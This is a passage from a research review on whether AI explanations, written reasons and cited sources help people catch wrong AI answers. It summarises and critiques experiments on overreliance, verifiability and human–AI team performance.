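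The GPT-4 group did worst on the objective measure of understanding. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with an estimate of what had influenced the classifier. This is an odd test of understanding, because someone may know what the classifier relied on and disagree with it. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up, so its results are less directly comparable with those of the other groups.

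People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were less likely to resist wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29) and no more accurate (0.05). He et al. suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, where people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. They did not test this directly, for example by having people explain the classifier step by step and then rate their understanding again.

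Chat had a large advantage in an earlier experiment. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, gave 45 healthcare workers factual questions about a model that predicts diabetes, such as how many people it had wrongly predicted not to have it. Of the questions they answered, the workers got 91.8% right with the chat and 66.1% with a dashboard. They were also about twice as fast with the chat.

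The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The healthcare workers could look up every answer in the interface, so the test measured how easily they could find a fact about the model. In the Delft study, people had to decide what such facts implied about a particular loan.

### Confidence about the subject

An assistant can also make people feel that they understand the subject they asked about. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four chatbots. The first gave full answers, like an ordinary chatbot. The second asked users to explain its answers in their own words, the third added counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints rather than solutions.

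The students had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and wrote an answer, which a researcher graded using a marking scheme. On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Students who had to explain the answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored 2.36.

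The researchers conclude that the ordinary chatbot made people overconfident. This may be true, but the evidence is weak:

- The differences in grades on the concept task were within what chance could produce.
- A self-rating of 4 out of 5 has no fixed equivalent on a test, so the two numbers don't show how overconfident anyone was.
- The discussion compares the 4.65 rating with a grade of 1.40, but the rating is from the concept task and the grade is from the puzzle.
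- Four of the six comparisons that the paper lists for the understanding questionnaire repeat the statistics for the grades exactly, so it is unclear whether the self-ratings really differed.

The result for the puzzle is stronger. Students who got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than users of the ordinary chatbot. But all three experimental chatbots also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes, so the hints may not account for the whole difference. Scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ noticeably between the four groups.

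### How think-aloud sessions and interviews work

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers record what they say. This captures thoughts that people might forget by the end of the task. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a list of questions but can follow up on interesting answers.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, used both methods with 19 people, nearly all graduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or which of three girls in a logic puzzle has an elder brother, and saw GPT-4 answer it once in one condition and ten times in the other. The interviewers later asked, "Were there specific moments or conditions that increased or decreased your trust?"

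Eleftheriou and colleagues interviewed 12 of their participants for 10 to 20 minutes. Their questions included "Did you start with your own plan before checking the LLM?" and "Did using that tool cause you to think more deeply?" The second question is leading, which is a particular concern because the researchers recruited some participants through personal networks.

Researchers often study the transcripts with thematic analysis. They label passages with short codes, such as "checks one answer against another", and group related codes into themes. Because two people may read the same remark differently, Swoopes and colleagues had two researchers label quotes independently and agree on a list of codes. They applied the list to ten participants' quotes, discussed their disagreements, revised the list and started again before labelling the other nine participants' quotes. Eleftheriou and colleagues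 discussed an initial set of codes as a team, but the lead author then labelled the remaining interviews alone.

### What people's accounts can establish

Interviews are a good way to find out which cues people notice. Several participants who saw ten answers compared them and took agreement as a sign that the answer was correct. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Relying on agreement is risky because a model can repeat the same misconception ten times.

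Interviews can also show that people draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. When the answers to the logic puzzle conflicted, one participant decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked about the lightbulb, thought the model was more knowledgeable because its answers contained different facts. Reactions like these could cancel out in an average. The questionnaires in this study, which included statements about how well people understood the system, showed no significant difference between one answer and ten, but with only 19 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

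Small samples also make interviews a poor guide to how common a motive is. Six of the 19 participants said a single answer was not enough to judge the model. Even if the 19 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 57%. The other 13 might also have agreed if asked directly.

A bigger problem is that people may be wrong about their own reasons. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud while doing the decision task with the plates of food. Many said that the similar photos made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw those photos. Some hadn't noticed that the main photo differed from the examples, or thought it was similar enough.

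Thinking aloud may also change what people do. Eight of these 11 participants preferred the photos, like most people in the proxy task but unlike most people who made the same decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. The difference may also be because these participants were mainly graduate students, while the online experiments used paid workers.

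Researchers sometimes treat a quote as if it explained a measured result. One user of the ordinary chatbot told Eleftheriou and colleagues that you "don't use that much brain cells" with it, and the paper says this directly explains the group's overconfidence and low scores. The remark suggests a possible cause of the low scores but can't confirm it. A student also said that explaining the answers back helps people remember them, but the researchers did not test anyone's memory later.

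Researchers can test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing the cue people say they relied on and seeing whether their behaviour changes. For example, they could show some people ten matching wrong answers and others just one, then compare how many in each group accept the answer. Kim and colleagues took this approach, using cues from think-aloud sessions to choose what to vary in their experiment.

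## Why explanations were expected to improve decisions, and when they do

Before chatbots became common, most experiments on explanations used classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not repay". Classifiers make mistakes, and researchers hoped explanations would help people see which outputs to reject. If people also kept accepting the correct outputs, a person and an AI could do better together than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

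### The four premises

This hope depends on four premises:

1. People pay attention to the explanation.
2. The explanation looks different when the AI's answer is wrong.
3. People can see the difference.
4. They act on it by rejecting the wrong answer.

On the shingles question, the reader has to read the written reason, notice that it supports a slightly different claim, and submit "no".

All four steps have to succeed, so the benefit can be small even if each one usually does. If each step succeeded in 70% of the cases that reached it, people would catch only 24% of the wrong answers this way.

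When a question has many possible answers, people who reject an AI's wrong answer still have to find the right one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always let both people tell whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with the AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%. Both use the AI perfectly, but their accuracy still depends mostly on their own ability.

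### Testing an AI that is no better than its users

Early results looked encouraging because people often made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done even better on its own. For example, when Vivian Lai and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. An explanation could produce a gain like this just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers.

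Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

| Task | Questions | People alone, in a pilot test | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) | 20 | 67% | 65% |

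Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation of either the recommended answer or the AI's top two answers. An adaptive version added the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. Explanations for the logic questions were written arguments of up to two sentences. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after each question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned 5 cents for each correct decision and an extra 50 cents if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

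On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in every condition on all three tasks. But none of the explanations led to significantly more correct decisions than the confidence score.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The evidence on wrong recommendations is limited because the AI was wrong on only 8 reviews in each set and 7 logic questions, so a few unusual reviews or questions could have affected the result.

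The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified one, people who saw an explanation of its recommended answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly by themselves, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious. Participants may also have learned to ignore the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

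### Where the argument breaks down

Bansal and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had used the AI. Of the people whose comments they analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to skim the reviews faster, which meant trusting the AI to pick out the important parts. The true figures are probably higher, because people leave things out of short comments, but many people still seem to read explanations for some purpose other than finding mistakes.

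An AI can give a good-looking explanation for a wrong answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, a film review begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies it as positive and highlights the praise. It would show the same kind of highlights for a positive review, so readers can't tell from them that the answer is wrong. A bad explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer.

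For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues took explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote their own arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and just as concisely. This removed most of the visible difference between the two, so participants could only tell them apart by following the logic. Kim and colleagues later produced their assistant's wrong answers in much the same way.

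In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 people predicted either whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years or whether people had a high income. A third had no AI, a third saw a classifier's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a simple rule explaining it. People followed the classifier more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But seeing the rules made no significant difference to how well people told its right predictions from its wrong ones, or to how many cases they got right. Of the 200 people who had the classifier's help, only 14 outperformed it, and 10 of those had not seen the rules.

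These rules probably couldn't have helped participants much. A rule shows which facts about a defendant led to the prediction, but defendants with the same age and record may behave differently, and the rule doesn't show which of them will reoffend.

The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people more cautious but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. When the AI's confidence was low, people agreed with it less often if the explanation gave the case for both answers than if it supported only the recommended one. But 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations in each set of reviews were correct. A general warning doesn't tell people which recommendations are wrong, and someone who became equally doubtful of all 25 would reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

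### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They compare two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, the AI highlights parts of a film review, and the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the answer.

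The written reason in the shingles example fails too, because it doesn't show whether shingles itself is contagious. A health agency's statement that people can't catch shingles from each other would answer that question and show that the assistant was wrong.

Fok and Weld compare good explanations to solutions of some mathematical puzzles, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a long time to colour a network of points with three colours so that no connected points match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. Some explanations let people confirm a correct answer but not rule out a wrong one. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, people can confirm this by following the path it draws. But if that path goes through a wall, the maze may still have another way out.

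This view makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. A justification worked out after reaching an answer may still let other people check that answer. A complete list of a large model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to someone deciding whether to accept the model's answer.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the person and AI together did outperform both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the person and AI together outperformed both.

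This perfect split is less convincing than it appears, because Fok and Weld were sorting experiments whose results were already public, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgment. They say that enabling verification is a matter of degree. A stricter test would have people rate how checkable the explanations are before anyone knows the results.

They also argue that reliance is appropriate when people go with whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, rather than only when the AI turns out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person who accepts the AI's answer has made a sensible choice even if that answer is wrong. By this standard, some of the overreliance in experiments is reasonable, because people couldn't check the answer and had good grounds to think the AI was more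 likely to be right.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even if they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, although not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. The researchers describe this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A person checks if

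(1 − *p*) × *d* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *d* is the chance that checking would catch and correct a mistake, *B* is how much more a correct answer is worth than a wrong one, and *C* is the cost of the effort.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, checking always reveals any mistake, and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and most people would not bother. Checking is also worth less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, checking is worth only 1 cent, although each mistake still costs 50 cents.

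An explanation can help by making it easier to check the AI's answer or by making the check more reliable. But it saves almost no effort when people can easily solve the problem themselves, and none when the explanation is as hard to follow as the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this is why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Deciding whether a review is positive is easy, and the arguments for the logic questions were hard to follow.

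They tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as directions such as "left, left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| Comparison | Small maze (10 × 10) | Medium maze (25 × 25) | Large maze (50 × 50) |
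|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path against no explanation | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
| Written path against no explanation | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path against written path | Not reported | Less overreliance with the highlighted path | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |

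The highlighted and written paths contained the same information, so the difference must come from how easily people could use it. To check the written path, people had to trace each step on the maze, but they could check the highlighted path just by looking for a place where it crossed a wall. The researchers had expected highlights to help on medium mazes as well, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

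In a smaller follow-up on large mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people reject a wrong answer when the mistake is obvious, so the last of the four premises may be the safest.

The other two studies involved rewards. In one, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, as the formula predicts. In the final study, people chose between 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. They would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more for help with a medium maze than with a small one.

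These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, though the conditions were favorable. By design, every wrong path contained a visible mistake, so the second premise always held. Bansal and colleagues did nearly the opposite with their logic questions, making the wrong arguments resemble the right ones. Real explanations probably fall between these two cases.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose two earlier studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI highlighted its answer in the text, much like the Einstein example. The researchers saw no large effect, stopped the studies early and did not report the numbers. They think even the longer, five-paragraph passages were too easy to skim. If so, an explanation has to save people a lot of work as well as let them check the answer. But they proposed this reason after seeing the disappointing result, and readers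 can't judge it without the data.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Some of the best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for how likely each image was to be free of defects or lesions. About half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas the score was based on.

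The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of people's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on images with a defect or lesion. This stops someone from getting a high score by calling every image normal.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 96% | 79% | 84% |
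| Accepted correct AI predictions | 94% | 99% | 72% | 82% |
| Accepted wrong AI predictions | 14% | 3% | 42% | 49% |
| Discrimination | 80 points | 96 points | 30 points | 33 points |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer with heatmaps. With them, the average factory worker slightly outperformed the AI (95.6% balanced accuracy), and the radiologists slightly outperformed theirs (82.2%). But nobody worked without the AI, so the experiments can't show whether people did better with it than they would have done alone.

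The factory task fits all four premises unusually well. The heatmap marked a spot on the picture that workers were already inspecting, so it was hard to miss. A reference image of a faultless board appeared next to the picture. If the AI had mistaken dust for a defect, the heatmap would mark the dust, and the worker could see the mistake at a glance and approve the board. Expertise may not have been essential, because Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers and found an improvement of 6.3 points.

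The radiologists' results look more like those of Bansal and colleagues. Heatmaps made radiologists accept more correct predictions but also more wrong ones, so their ability to tell the two apart barely changed. This is likely because a heatmap can show a radiologist where to look but not whether a faint shadow is a lesion, whereas a missing component on a circuit board is plain to see. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps (90.4%), and improved because they raised fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms mean fewer unnecessary scans, but this benefit came mainly from agreeing with the AI more often.

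The figures for wrong predictions are uncertain in both experiments because, judging by its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong on only about five images in each. The images also contained more defects and lesions than these experts would normally see.

Expert knowledge doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, studied 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity who used an AI to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. In contrast to the factory experiment, explanations didn't improve their performance. They didn't make the task feel more demanding either, but people who saw them reported lower trust. Their comments suggest that they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and that seeing where the AI separated malicious domains from safe ones may have made cases more ambiguous. Learning that an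 AI uses different criteria may give an expert a reason to doubt it in general, but doesn't show whether a particular domain is malicious.

### What 106 experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

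On average, people did better with an AI than alone (*g* = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Studies that only compare people with and without AI will therefore look much more positive. For example, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, found favourable results in 76 of 87 such comparisons.

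The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the premise that people must be able to tell when an explanation is wrong, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

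The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose between fixed options, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.27). They did better on average when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this could have been due to chance, and only about 10% of the results came from creative tasks.

The researchers also tested whether explanations were a moderator, a feature of the experiments that makes the effect larger or smaller. They found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without confidence scores. They suggest paying less attention to both and instead studying how to divide work between people and AI.

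This advice may go too far. It relies on comparing different experiments, which also varied in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see an explanation. The results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that they had too few experiments to test whether explanations work better in some circumstances. Explanations that people can check could still help, even if explanations show no benefit on average. Only 5 of the 29 results that Fok and Weld list involved such explanations. If the mix in the meta-analysis was similar, its average mostly reflects explanations that gave people no way to verify the answer.

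## Written reasons given with an answer

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a chatbot's written reasons help people reject wrong answers. In most of these experiments, people who saw reasons accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. This happened even though written reasons ought to be easier to check than a classifier's highlighted words, because they usually contain facts that a reader can look up.

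### Why wrong answers come with good reasons

Chatbots rarely give an answer without an explanation. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because people prefer longer responses. Developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and psychologists have found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. The people choosing can see how detailed a response is even when they don't know whether it is correct.

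A model can also generate arguments for either side of a question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to justify the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins as a baseball manager. The response repeated that he ranked third. When asked to explain why the same claim was false, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth. Both responses cited Wikipedia and gave the same total of 2,326 wins.

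In this case, the researchers had asked for the false argument. But Kim and colleagues, who obtained reasons for wrong answers in a similar way, say those reasons resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

### Early experiments with headlines and fact-checking

Si and colleagues had 80 people judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and some saw a verdict with a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs.

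| | Claim only | Wikipedia paragraphs | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | Not reported | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Explanations saved people a lot of time, but when the verdict was wrong, people did worse than with no help. The AI judged 78% of the claims correctly, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting its verdict. Another group, which saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, took 2.7 minutes per claim and still got only 43% right when the verdict was wrong. Each group had just 16 people, and GPT-3.5 was much weaker than today's models, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current chatbots.

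Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, studied trust rather than accuracy. They asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who gets headline suggestions from an AI. When people rated the suggestions one at a time, their trust averaged nearly 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between suggestions with and without reasons, even when the researchers had told the model to give false reasons. But when people ranked suggestions side by side, they placed those with reasons higher, and those with false reasons below those with ordinary ones.

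Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably a better guide to everyday use than the rankings. The rankings are also hard to interpret because the suggestion without reasons in this comparison opened with a claim that the model had thought carefully. Some participants said that this kind of phrase made them trust it less, so they may have been ranking the phrase rather than the lack of reasons. The researchers didn't test whether the ordinary reasons were faithful, and a headline has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether anyone trusted the AI too much.

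### How people used ChatGPT's reasons

In June 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer a general question, a health or legal question, and a maths problem. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first responses and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when agreeing with a wrong response (6.15 out of 7) as with a correct one (5.97).

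Participants then tried the same questions again, with suggested follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their final answer in 3 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8.

Sources seemed more useful. In 11 tasks across the two rounds, participants answered correctly although ChatGPT had answered wrongly, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. For example, ChatGPT got the size of a Go board wrong in a problem about doubling grains of rice, and one participant noticed only after opening a source.

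Nine participants thought ChatGPT's responses gave at least some account of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because its maths solutions were set out step by step. A few others, mostly with technical knowledge of language models, disagreed. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to give "answers that look like an explanation".

### The effects of reasons and sources

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues used 12 factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The reasons were a paragraph long. The sources were three real, relevant links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

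| | Answer only | With reasons | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Discrimination | −11 points | −5 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Confidence when the AI was correct (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
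| Wanted to ask a follow-up when the AI was correct | 71% | 28% | 34% | 13% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up when the AI was wrong | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

When the answer was correct and had no sources, adding reasons multiplied the odds that people would accept it by about 1.8. Reasons seem to have improved people's discrimination between correct and wrong answers when there were no sources, from −11 to −5 points, and to have reduced it slightly when there were sources. Averaged over both cases, reasons raised acceptance of correct answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. The researchers report no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether the answer was correct. Reasons therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general.

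Sources did help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. When an answer came without reasons, adding sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer only 37% of the time even if they had opened a source, and 24% if they hadn't. Broken or irrelevant links would presumably help less, and might make a wrong answer look more credible.

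Which version works best depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where half its answers were wrong, people were correct 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with reasons alone. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would be correct 71% of the time with sources alone, 75% with reasons alone and 77% with both. Reasons alone would give better results than sources alone once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

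### Reasons that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 sets of reasons for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, the assistant wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the reasons contradicted themselves and 83% of the time when they didn't.

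Kim and colleagues conclude that contradictions can reduce overreliance, but they base this on only three questions. The contradictions arose by accident, so people may have had other grounds to doubt those answers. For example, one answer implied that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, and some participants may have already known about echidnas. None of the correct answers came with contradictory reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected such answers just as readily. People also still accepted most of the contradictory responses, almost as often as they accepted wrong answers without reasons (73%).

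The earlier fact-checking experiment gives some support for the idea. When people saw only an explanation and correctly overruled it, they mentioned a contradiction in 41% of cases. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A careful reader can catch this kind of mistake without knowing anything about the subject. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people will have fewer chances to catch mistakes this way.

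### Newer tests on students, skin and logic

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people facts about a student or an adult and GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student passed a course or the adult had a high income. Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with neutral reasons than without any, but none of the styles significantly changed their accuracy. An unplanned analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. People who saw the extremely persuasive reasons took longer to decide and did not clearly follow the AI more.

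Like the rules for predicting reoffending, these reasons probably couldn't have helped much, because they can't confirm whether a particular student passed.

In a study of skin diagnosis, the effect of written reasons depended on people's expertise. The study had nearly 800 participants, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when it came alone and by 21.1% when it came with written reasons. A correct diagnosis improved their accuracy more when it came with reasons. Primary care physicians were not significantly more or less accurate with reasons than with the diagnosis alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

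*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened entries to a competition for social innovations. AI recommendations improved their decisions, as judged against an expert panel. Adding written reasons made them follow the AI more, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions further. There may be no fact that settles whether an idea is promising, in which case the evaluators had little to check the reasons against.

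The best result for written reasons comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six. Students who saw the AI's reasons as well as its answers were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the AI itself. The students who saw the reasons accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%).

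Bansal and colleagues found no such gain with questions from the same test, perhaps because they had made their arguments for wrong answers resemble those for right ones. ChatGPT-5's wrong arguments supported its own mistakes, so their flaws may have been easier to see. Cohen and colleagues also tested arguments from the earlier experiment, and students who saw those were right only 55.5% of the time. Readers can also check the answer to a logic question using only the question itself, which they can't do with a prediction about a student's grades.

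The result needs repeating, because each version had only 20 students and the AI was wrong on only four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers. One of the two is probably a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in corrections was significant.

### More confidence, but not more accuracy

Cohen and colleagues found a different pattern with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a grid. In a small study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was about 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

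In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) argue that good explanations often fail to improve decisions. They used a model that forecasts one household's weekly electricity use and calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, had contributed to a forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into short explanations. Explanations from the same process had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality in *From XAI to Stories* (2026), although the raters were also language models.

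The new experiments also had no human participants. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took the place of users and, for example, classified the error in a forecast as small, medium, large or very large.

| | No explanation | Explanation of this forecast | Explanation of a different forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. Explaining the wrong forecast raised confidence almost as much as explaining the right one, which suggests that the models were responding to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. But both increases were small, and the increase for the wrong forecast narrowly missed statistical significance. In three of the other four experiments, explanations made no significant difference to confidence.

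The clearest result came from a test in which the researchers changed the household's past electricity use to levels that made no sense for the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanations, and 15% when they did. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its output and still hide that the output is wrong. Here, the explanations correctly identified which inputs had driven each forecast, but presented the absurd inputs as if they were normal.

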